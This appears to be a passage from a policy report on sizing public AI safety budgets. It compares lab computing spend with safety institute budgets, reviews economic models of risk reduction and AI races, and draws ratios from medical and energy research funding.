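It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept its pledge. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and there is no public figure for how much computing alignment research received under the pledge. This is weak evidence about how much OpenAI spends on safety now, since other teams may do similar work. But it does show that a percentage means little unless the company also states what it is a percentage of and lets someone check.

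More recent commitments have not solved this. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 does not set how much computing goes to safety research. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for a much larger share, at least a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use.

### Charitable money

Charities fund safety research too, sometimes alongside governments. The largest recent figure connected with a lab is a $2 billion charge that Anthropic recorded in the third quarter of 2026 for matching its employees' donations, which is 25 times the British institute's yearly budget.

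Very little of the charge can be counted as safety funding yet. It covers donations to charity in general, and it was a non-cash expense, so it does not show how much money charities had to spend that quarter. If 5 percent eventually went to AI safety, that would be $100 million, more than the British institute spends in a year, while 1 percent would be $20 million. Employees of a frontier lab may well care more about AI safety than most donors do, but the accounts give no basis for choosing between those percentages.

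New private fortunes could make charitable funding for safety grow quickly, and that possibility matters more to governments than the precise sum. The field might then run short of people before it ran short of money. Charities that depend on donations from one lab's employees may also be poorly suited to testing that lab's products.

### The ratios

Anthropic's computing costs $5.56 billion a quarter, or about $2.5 million an hour. CAISSI's $10 million appropriation would cover about four hours of that, and the British institute's annual budget of about $80 million would cover 31 hours.

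At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, $10 million covers a little over two hours of Anthropic's bill. A year earlier, it would have covered nearly 16. CAISSI's appropriation did not change in that time, so the comparison is a better measure of Anthropic's growth than of the adequacy of public testing.

The annual figures in the table below assume that Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third and that 73 percent of its computing is research, a share that may be too high because of free users. They also assume that OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing, half of it on research.

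| Private spending in 2026 | Amount | Per dollar for CAISSI | Per dollar for the British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety computing | About $1.3 billion | $130 | $16 |
| Research computing at Anthropic and OpenAI | About $46 billion | $4,600 | $570 |
| All computing at Anthropic and OpenAI | About $79 billion | $7,900 | $980 |
| AI capital expenditure worldwide | About $1 trillion | $100,000 | $12,500 |

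The research ratio also depends on which government budget is counted, and using the $56 million for NIST's whole AI programme would cut it from 4,600 to about 820. Each column compares companies that sell worldwide with a single country's budget, although one institute's findings can help other governments. The American, British and Canadian institutes together receive about $97 million a year, or $1 for every $470 that the two labs spend on research computing.

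Spending on research computing is the best denominator for judging whether public testing is keeping up with the labs, because research produces the new abilities that institutes have to test. The denominator should also include staff costs once companies publish them separately.

Total computing is a suitable measure for questions about how widely people use AI and how much companies could pay toward oversight. An agency that tracks accidents after release has more to do when customers use models more, even if research has slowed, so the computing that serves customers is a better guide to its workload than the computing that trains the next model.

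Capital expenditure is most useful for planning several years ahead, because today's data centres determine how much AI companies can run later. The ratio of one year's worldwide capital expenditure to Britain's multi-year commitment of about $480 million is roughly 2,100 to 1, instead of 12,500 to 1.

Comparisons based on long-term contracts can also mislead. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, but the payments run until 2045. Only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is about 7,000 times CAISSI's $10 million. Using the full $895 billion would raise the ratio to about 90,000 to 1.

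Companies' safety spending is the right comparison for a government that wants to know whether its money adds much to the field. At $16 to $1, the British institute could not match even one lab's general safety research. It can do more by choosing work the labs neglect, or by running tests whose results people trust because no lab paid for them.

If governments use a ratio as a budget rule, the choice of denominator can change public spending by billions of dollars. One percent of the two labs' spending on research computing would be $460 million a year, 1 percent of their spending on all computing would be $790 million, and 1 percent of worldwide capital expenditure would be $10 billion.

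Such a rule would also make the budget rise and fall with the price of chips. Anthropic's quarterly computing bill grew sevenfold between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so a CAISSI budget that followed it would have risen from $10 million to $71 million in fifteen months. Some of that growth came from costly short-term contracts, and Epoch AI found that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Public testers also rent chips, but a price rise adds much less to their costs. In IFP's $84 million plan for an equipped American centre, computing costs about $6 million, so a 30 percent price rise would add less than $2 million, while a rule that tracked the companies' bills would add $25 million.

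## Economic models of how much to spend

Economists can use a model to calculate how much safety work is worth buying, if someone can supply its inputs. In the most direct attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a country should give up to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction.

Jones starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response. Jones grants that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. But if people gave up that much to avoid a risk of that size, a similar risk from AI might justify a similar sacrifice.

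### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, AI causes extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life, worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

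Here u converts consumption into well-being and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good whether it goes to consumption or to safety, so u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Jones rearranges this condition to show what determines s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He assumes the risk is 1 percent over the next two decades. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. It comes to about 180 years, based on the standard $10 million a life and average American consumption of $56,000 a year.

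Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP. American GDP is about $28 trillion at Jones's figure of $85,000 a person, so 1.8 percent would be about $500 billion a year. The calculation excludes the value of future generations.

### Jones's results

Holding effectiveness at 0.01 is only a shortcut, because each dollar should remove less risk as the best projects run out. The full model therefore uses a specific curve:

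δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The risk with no spending is δ₀, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people paying, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on it. At baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk, and the danger arrives in ten years.

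On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best level falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

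Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

A simple test identifies the runs with no spending. If the first dollar of safety spending returns less than a dollar of benefit, later dollars return even less, and the best budget is zero. The return on the first dollar is

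αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(y).

At baseline, αN = −10 × ln(1 − 0.5) = 6.93. After ten years a person has less life left, so Jones reduces its value from $10 million to $7.5 million, and with discounting it comes to about 122 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is then worth 0.5% × 122 = 0.61 years of consumption. Multiplying 6.93 by 0.61 gives 4.2, so the first dollar appears to return about four dollars. (Jones uses an approximation that gives 3.)

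### A mismatch of units

That return is ten times too high, at least in the March 2025 working paper. The 6.93 applies to giving up a whole decade's income, but the 122 is the value of a life in years of consumption. A life is therefore worth 12.2 decades of consumption, so the first dollar returns about 42 cents.

Anyone can check this without the model. At 15.8 percent a year, the average American would give up about $88,000 of consumption over the decade. The risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones values removing the entire 1 percent risk at $100,000 a person, so the baseline budget would cost nearly as much as eliminating the risk is worth, but would remove only a third of it.

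The shortcut has the same flaw. Its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's income. Spread over a decade, that is 0.18 percent a year, or about $50 billion. The result stays above zero only because the shortcut holds effectiveness at 0.01, whereas in the full model effectiveness falls toward zero as spending does.

With consistent units, the best budget is zero at Jones's baseline and would be zero in most of his 10 million runs. But the return on the first dollar rises in proportion to the risk, and his baseline risk of 1 percent is low for the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The table solves his equation for several levels of risk, leaving his other baseline inputs unchanged.

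| Risk with no spending | Best yearly share of GDP, with Jones's units | Best yearly share, with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. The model therefore still supports very large budgets if the survey's estimates are right, but no spending if the risk is 1 percent and money reduces it as effectively as Jones assumes. Experts' risk estimates vary so widely that the recommended budget ranges from zero to trillions of dollars.

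How much to spend also depends on attitudes to risk. Jones assigns a value of 2 to θ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with θ above 1 tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much growth AI brings. With θ at 1 or below, the planner accepts far more risk, and even more as growth speeds up. In their revised abstract of April 2026, they conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify "substantial" investment in safety, a term that could describe almost any budget discussed so far.

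### How much risk a dollar removes

Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. His baseline implies that the first $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by about one in eight million, saving about 40 American lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $400 million, so the spending would cost more than it is worth.

But the assumption comes from imagining what a year's GDP ($28 trillion) would achieve, and actual safety budgets are thousands of times smaller. A smooth curve drawn through that figure is a poor guide to what the first billion dollars would achieve. That billion might remove a hundred times as much risk as the curve implies if it paid for the most promising research in a young field, or none if the problem needs a breakthrough that more money wouldn't speed up.

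A cost-benefit analysis can also work backwards to find the smallest effect that would justify the spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take this approach to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They use published estimates to put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in the next decade at about 1.85 percent, which gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one.

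Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures costing up to $400 billion over the decade and suppose it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. The benefit is worth $646 billion even if each life is valued at a low $7 million, all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade, and they are discounted at a steep 7 percent a year. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

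Their figure of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment. They ask readers to picture many worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim is modest, but it implies that the package would remove about twenty times as much risk per dollar as in Jones's baseline. The two analyses differ mostly in this number, since they use similar values for a life and similar levels of total risk.

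Shulman and Thornley allot up to $10 billion of the $400 billion to AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year over the decade, and most of the rest to defences against pandemics. The AI spending therefore has to be justified by its own benefits, not those of the whole package. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000, which looks achievable if the risk from AI is anywhere near the survey estimates. Spending $1 billion a year would be a hundred times CAISI's appropriation for 2026, but about a five-hundredth of what Jones's shortcut suggests before the correction.

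Both analyses' figures hold even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave future generations out of the case for spending, because an argument that gives overwhelming weight to everyone who might ever live would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, and most worthwhile measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway.

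Jones's model also leaves out the supply of researchers. IFP budgets $350,000 per person for the American testing centre. At that rate, one percent of American GDP, or $280 billion, would employ 800,000 people. No country could find that many competent AI safety researchers in a few years. Bidding for the existing ones would raise their pay without adding much research, so the return on extra money would fall faster than it does in Jones's model.

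One reply is that spending in the model needn't mean research. Most of what Americans "spent" on Covid was economic activity they gave up. Similarly, a company gives up income to reduce risk when it delays a profitable model until it has tested it, or moves chips from training to safety experiments. Such sacrifices could be very large without anyone hiring 800,000 people. But they wouldn't appear in a government's budget, so a total that includes them is less relevant to public spending.

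### From a total to a public budget

None of these analyses divides the total between governments and companies. The division takes one more step. Let S* be the total safety spending a country wants and S₀ what companies and charities would spend if the government spent nothing. Suppose each public dollar crowds out c private ones. If the government spends G, private spending becomes S₀ − cG, and the total is

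S₀ + (1 − c)G.

Setting this equal to S* and solving for G gives the public budget:

G = (S* − S₀)/(1 − c).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country wants $3 billion of safety work a year and private funders would supply $1.5 billion on their own. If public money displaced no private money, the government would need to add $1.5 billion. If each public dollar displaced 25 cents of private money (c = 0.25), the government would need to add $2 billion, because private spending would fall to $1 billion. If each public dollar drew in 25 cents of private money (c = −0.25), the government would need to add only $1.2 billion.

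At c = 0.5, the government would have to pay the full $3 billion and companies would stop paying altogether. The formula fails for higher values of c, since private spending can't fall below zero. For the same reason, c hardly matters to budgets on Jones's scale. If the desired total is $280 billion and companies spend a few billion, the government must provide nearly all of it, whatever companies do in response. Displacement matters most when the desired total is only two or three times what private funders already spend, as it is for the more modest AI safety targets. Estimates of c come from research grants in other fields.

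The formula treats private safety spending as a perfect substitute for public spending, which is wrong for independent testing. A company's test of its own model does not give outsiders the same assurance as an independent test, so the private spending that counts toward S₀ for this kind of work may be close to zero, even at a lab with a large safety team. The formula therefore works better when applied to one kind of safety work at a time than to the whole field.

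Jones's model also doesn't specify where the money would come from. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

### When safety competes with capability for chips

In Jones's model, people pay for safety by consuming less. A lab also has to use some of its computing for safety research, and Gan works out whether that computing should come from capability research or from serving customers when a regulator wants more safety research.

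His lab begins by using half its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. The regulator tries to lower that chance, but it may not deprive customers of more than the equivalent of about two months of service or delay any advance by more than a year.

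The danger in any month is

[h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

The term h is the danger of keeping a model of a given strength in use, and k is the added danger of each step to a stronger one. Slower progress leaves the total danger from the steps unchanged but prolongs exposure at every level. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

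If customers give up the computing, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If they give up the same total but more of it early, the chance falls to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Under this early plan, safety starts with more than a third of all computing and drops back to 5 percent by the halfway point. If the baseline chance is 25 percent, the early plan lowers it to 14 percent.

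Taking chips from capability research, by contrast, slows progress. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it ends. Gan finds that the chips should come only from customers if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the computing once capability research ends. Below this threshold, some should come from capability research too.

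The threshold depends heavily on how the lab initially divides its computing between research and customers. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent, a small cut barely delays progress, and the chips should come from research regardless of how much computing customers can use. Anthropic's 73 percent would favour cutting research, but that figure includes computing for free users, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. Giving up more chips also favours cutting research, because customers miss each further chip more as they have fewer left.

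The reductions in risk deserve less confidence than the reasoning about who pays. The starting risk of 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered it "for the sake of example". Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, a figure from the same example. When he tries lower starting risks, he reduces the effect of the pause to match, so the early plan cuts the risk by roughly half in every case, such as from 10 percent to 5.3 percent or from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The halving therefore mostly reflects his assumption about how well safety research works. In a variant where the danger continues after the 18 months, a plan with constant shares leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

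Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research also limits what a government could promise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay only if it knows a lower bound on that productivity. A lab has to accumulate enough safety knowledge before the deadline, and without the lower bound nobody can say how long this would take.

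Gan measures lost service but doesn't put a dollar value on it, so his results don't show how much a government should spend. They are still relevant to how it spends the money. If a government funds safety research at a lab while chips are scarce, the lab has to take chips from other work. If it leaves capability research untouched, its customers get less service. A rule on how labs divide their computing could move the same chips without a grant, and the government would pay only for enforcement.

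### Races and the pace of progress

A lab with rivals may respond to public money differently from a lab without them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to win but leaves less for safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and the winner's AI is more dangerous.

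Once enough firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though they expect it to do more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

The same cutoff determines whether giving firms more resources helps. With few competitors, a better-funded firm can afford more safety as well as more speed, and the risk falls, but in a crowded race extra resources raise it. Subsidies that labs can spend as they like, including cheap public computing, could therefore increase the risk. It's hard to know which side of the cutoff today's market is on, so money tied to particular safety work is the safer choice. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a cautious public competitor can help in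 some conditions, because private firms slow down in response. Such a competitor would need a frontier lab's budget, which no AI institute has.

Faster safety research may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop AI. Disaster becomes possible once the leading AI is more capable than existing safety methods can handle. Evenly matched firms can both pause if they are only slightly past that point, but both race if they are far past it. Racing remains a possible outcome even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. If this is right, money spent on safety research achieves more before AI passes that point than after.

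The model also suggests a benefit from testing that Jones's model leaves out. As Gan notes in reviewing it, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their systems are. Public evaluation that revealed each lab's progress could help rivals trust one another enough to slow down, which would be useful even if the tests found no dangerous fault.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead a firm to hold back and let rivals discover the problems rather than rush, so that too few firms enter. Firms are more likely to rush when being first is very profitable and their systems are similar, which fairly describes the leading labs.

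Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing capability does not always reduce risk, so safety spending is not necessarily worthwhile just because it slows capability. A world that stops developing once it has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses still faces their danger every year, whereas faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage and may bring solutions sooner. Progress also makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety. In their model, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

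The argument has limits that matter for AI. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledged that acceleration can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. Training a new model before anyone understands the last one could well be dangerously fast. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that wealth alone doesn't make countries safe, because rich ones may still build dangerous weapons for fear of falling behind their rivals. In *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties danger to how much people consume, though new technology is the more likely source.

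The argument still has some force for a public funder. Spending to improve safety methods at each level of capability lowers risk whether faster or slower AI development is safer, while the effect of only slowing AI down is uncertain.

### Two rules of thumb

Some people have proposed simple targets, set as shares of research spending or computing. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on public funders and large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

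Bengio and his co-authors support the one-third figure by arguing that the stakes are high, that safety made up only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, and that safety funding should be comparable to capability funding. They don't derive the figure from a model. Their list of safety work includes bias and ordinary reliability, so a company could reach a third partly through work it would do anyway for its customers.

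Gan's results happen to give the one-third figure some support. In his best plan that changes the split only once, safety gets about 34 percent of the lab's combined safety and capability computing at first, then 9 percent from about a third of the way through. A constant third would therefore be too high later on, though this result depends on a limit on lost service that Gan chose himself. A higher limit would give safety a larger share.

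A third is a large sum for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $46 billion a year on research computing by the estimates above, and a third of that is about $15 billion. The rule can give odd results for governments, because it ties public safety spending to public AI research when the danger comes mostly from private research. A government with a $3 billion AI research programme would have to spend $1 billion on safety, while one that funded no AI research would have to spend nothing, even if the world's leading labs were in its capital.

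*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, goes much further. It suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability. The project's team is confident in measures this strict only once AI can fully automate software engineering, and recommends starting with trials in which 5 to 20 percent of computing goes to safety.

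Gan's equations assume that progress varies with the square root of the computing power behind it, so the full version, which cuts capability research from 50 percent to 5 percent, would stretch the 18 months to about 33. That 15-month delay is three months over his one-year limit, which reflects the AI Futures Project's own estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The plan might still be worth it if the risk is 75 percent and China also slows down, but it would be hard to justify at a risk of 2 or 3 percent.

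A minimum share would shift public spending to enforcement, because the companies would pay for the computing themselves. A quarter of the computing at Anthropic and OpenAI costs about $20 billion a year. The government would need auditors with access to the labs and a way to measure how capable unreleased models are. AI institutes already do similar work, and it would cost a small fraction of $20 billion.

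### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also advances capability, as training on human feedback did. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work under its 25 percent minimum would speed up capability as much as another 5 percent of computing would. In Gan's equations, this speedup shortens the 33 months to about 28, which brings the plan back within the one-year limit but also leaves less time to learn.

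Gan reaches a similar result for a regulator that must fix the computing shares before knowing how safety research works. Misjudging the productivity of safety research adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in his main case. Failing to foresee that safety research will also advance capability adds up to 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed chips, because the regulator assigns too little computing to safety research. Capability arrives sooner than planned and customers lose less, so the regulator could have assigned more.

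This does not make every such project worth funding. Suppose a $100 million programme averts $500 million of harm through safer models but also speeds up the race, which adds $150 million of harm. The programme is still worth funding, because its net benefit of $350 million exceeds its cost. If it added more than $400 million of harm, it would not be. The calculation should also include the benefits of more capable AI, and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, the harm from speed may be smaller than it first appears.

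The AI Futures Project would discourage companies from counting capability research toward the safety minimum by having them publish the results. A company would have little reason to bear the full cost of research that it then had to share with its competitors. However, published capability research can still make every lab faster, even if it gives no single lab an advantage. Research on the newest models may also require some secrecy, because publishing every detail would reveal how they were built.

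The bigger difficulty for public budgets is that government money can displace private spending. In the formula, c is likely to be high for safety methods that also make products better. At c = 0.9, a government must spend $10 to add $1 of research. A public programme to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably could face displacement that high, while public money for tests that reveal hidden dangerous abilities would probably displace much less.

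## Public and private research spending in medicine and energy

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so one way to set a budget is to copy the ratio of public to private spending from a field where governments and companies have shared the cost of research for decades, usually medicine or energy. In both, public funders now spend about a third as much as companies do. A third of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on research computing would be about $15 billion a year, more than 150 times the combined budgets of the American, British and Canadian AI safety institutes. Whether that is a sensible target depends on what the money buys in each field and how the budgets reached their current size.

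### Medical research budgets

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, has $47.5 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). About 82 percent of its regular budget goes to more than 300,000 outside researchers at some 2,500 universities, hospitals and other institutions, and another 11 percent pays for NIH's own scientists.

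BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports that the 16 largest drug companies spent $159.1 billion on research and development in 2025, down from $165 billion the year before. NIH had $47.0 billion in 2025, or 30 cents for each dollar these companies spent.

The public share used to be larger. The earlier company figures in the table come from the lobby group Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), as reported in Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade* and Life Sciences IP Review's *PhRMA members invested $71.4bn in R&D in 2017*.

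| Year | NIH budget | Company research | NIH money per company dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $29.3 billion | $51 billion (PhRMA members) | 57 cents |
| 2017 | $34.3 billion | $71.4 billion (PhRMA members) | 48 cents |
| 2021 | $42.9 billion | $102 billion (PhRMA members) | 42 cents |
| 2025 | $47.0 billion | $159.1 billion (16 largest companies) | 30 cents |

The last row covers a different group of companies, so the fall since 2021 is only approximate. The table also compares one country's public spending with companies' worldwide research spending. PhRMA's members spent almost $80 billion inside the United States in 2021, and counting only that amount, NIH spent 54 cents for every dollar the companies spent, instead of 42.

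NIH's share fell even though its budget grew by 60 percent from 2013 to 2025, because company spending grew much faster. Endpoints News points out that the extra company money did not bring a matching rise in new kinds of drug, partly because drugs now cost more to develop. As with chip prices, higher costs change the ratio without changing what public research is worth. Keeping NIH at 57 cents would have required a budget of about $91 billion in 2025.

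### Who pays for what in medicine

NIH and drug companies mostly pay for different stages of drug research. According to *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, the government has typically funded basic research, and industry has turned the results into products. This fits Arrow's reasoning about which research companies will fund. Any company can use the discovery that a certain protein helps tumours grow. But a company that has patented a molecule that blocks the protein has good reason to pay for trials in patients, because the results help sell only that molecule.

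Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, estimated how much NIH spent on the research behind 356 drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2019. They left out vaccines, antimicrobials and a few other groups. For each drug, they searched a database of medical papers for the drug's name and for its target, the molecule in the body that it acts on. They counted papers that mentioned the drug as applied research and papers that mentioned only the target as basic research. If an NIH grant had supported a paper published before the drug's approval, they counted one year of that grant's funding as spending on the drug.

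NIH spent $187 billion on research connected with 354 of the 356 drugs, and 83 percent of that money went to basic research on targets. Companies sponsored more than 99 percent of the product launches.

The public cost per drug depends on how one counts basic research. NIH spent an average of $1.44 billion on each of the 86 drugs that were the first to act on a new target, including an allowance for trials of failed drugs. Cleary and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that companies spent $1.5 billion per drug, so by this count the public spent 96 cents for every dollar companies spent.

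But research on a target can lead to more than one drug. Cleary and colleagues found an average of 2.85 approved drugs per target, so they also divided the $1.34 billion spent on a typical new target by 2.85, which gives $472 million. Adding $52 million for research on the drug itself and $75 million for failed trials brings the public cost to $599 million, or 40 cents for each dollar companies spend. If basic research is excluded because scientists would have done it even without a drug in view, the public cost falls to $127 million, or 8 cents.

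The full $1.44 billion is the right figure for a government that wants to know the cost of opening up a new drug target, because basic research has to come before the first drug. The $599 million is the better average across all drugs. Excluding basic research entirely makes little sense, since that is mainly what public money pays for in this field.

How to account for time is also in some dispute. Companies tie up money for years before they can sell anything, and adding a return of 10.5 percent a year for the wait raises their cost from $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion a drug. Governments can borrow at lower rates. Adding 3 percent a year to public spending brings NIH's cost for the first drug on a new target to $1.73 billion, or 62 cents per dollar of company cost. If the rate for NIH is also 10.5 percent, its cost is slightly higher than the companies'.

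The grant data have errors in both directions. They can count research on a protein that contributed nothing to the drug that later acted on it, and they omit charities, other governments, tax credits and much of the work on general research tools. Company costs are also uncertain. A second estimate, covering 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, implies a cost of about $1 billion per drug, including failures. At that cost, the public share would be 58 cents with basic research spread across several drugs.

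Cleary and colleagues argue from their results that the public should get a return comparable to the companies', for instance through drug prices. This argument is about how to divide the gains from past research. To decide whether to give NIH another billion dollars, Congress would instead need studies of what happened when grants rose or fell.

### Energy research budgets

Governments spent about $55 billion on energy research and demonstration projects in 2024, and companies spent about $160 billion, according to *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. Governments therefore spent about 34 cents for every dollar companies spent, close to the latest figure for medicine.

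The resemblance depends partly on which industries count as energy. Carmakers account for an estimated $85 billion of the company total, which they spend on making vehicles more efficient and running them on electricity. Without the carmakers, the public share rises to 73 cents, though that figure is too high because some of the public money also goes to vehicle research.

The IEA had to estimate the carmakers' figure, since companies rarely say how much of their research concerns energy. Volkswagen's research budget of about $23 billion a year also covers safety, driver comfort and software. In China, where the state owns many of the largest energy companies, some spending may appear in both the public and the corporate totals. AI research is similarly hard to separate from the rest of Google's or Meta's accounts.

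Public spending on energy research has changed far more than the problem it addresses. Members of the International Energy Agency spent 0.1 percent of GDP on it in 1980, after two oil crises, and much of that went to nuclear power. By 2002, spending in the richer countries had fallen by half in real terms. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, linked cheaper fuel and the end of the cold war to the decline in public attention. Spending has since passed its 1980 peak in real terms, but because economies have grown too, it is still less than 0.05 percent of GDP.

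The recovery in public spending on energy research has recently stalled. Worldwide spending grew by about 10 percent a year for seven years, then fell slightly after 2023, a year in which the European Union made unusually large awards to demonstration projects. The IEA estimates that the US federal budget for energy research fell by 8 percent in 2025.

Companies had cut their spending on energy research along with governments. Daniel Kammen and Gregory Nemet reported in *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (2005) that American companies halved theirs between 1991 and 2003. In the early 1980s, energy companies had spent more on research than drug companies, but by 2005 drug companies were spending ten times as much.

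Under a fixed ratio of public to private spending, governments would have had to cut energy research in the 1990s because companies were cutting theirs. But burning fossil fuels was still causing harm, and a government that expects companies to neglect a problem has more reason to step in when they do less.

### How people set targets for energy research

Some advocates did try to work out a budget from the size of the harm. Schock, Fulkerson and colleagues (1997), in *How Much is Energy R&D Worth?*, treated research as insurance against climate change, oil-price shocks, air pollution and power disruptions. For each risk they calculated

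V = C × p × E,

where C is the cost of the loss, p is the chance of suffering it, and E is the share of the cost that research would remove, allowing for the chance that the research fails.

For climate change, they assumed that better technology could cut the world's cost of holding carbon dioxide at 550 parts per million by $1 trillion. They put the chance that countries would have to meet that limit at 25 percent, which made the technology worth $250 billion. America's share, in proportion to its emissions, was about a quarter of that, or roughly $4 billion a year for 15 years. They multiplied this by 0.5 to 0.8 because the research had a good but not certain chance of succeeding, and arrived at $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

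Adding the other three risks brought the total to between $5 billion and $8 billion a year, compared with the $1.3 billion that the Energy Department was spending. Schock and colleagues acknowledged that this total was somewhat too high, because a more efficient car, for example, reduces several of the risks at once. They also admitted that they could not justify the 25 percent. Three of the four worked for the Energy Department or its laboratories, which would have received much of the extra money.

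The formula also treats E as a single number that doesn't depend on the budget, so it would give the same $2 billion to $3 billion whether the research cost $500 million a year or $10 billion. It therefore shows the most a government should pay for a given result. In the notation used earlier, it estimates B(G) at one point but not its slope. This weakness matters for AI because Shulman and Thornley's break-even calculation has a similar form.

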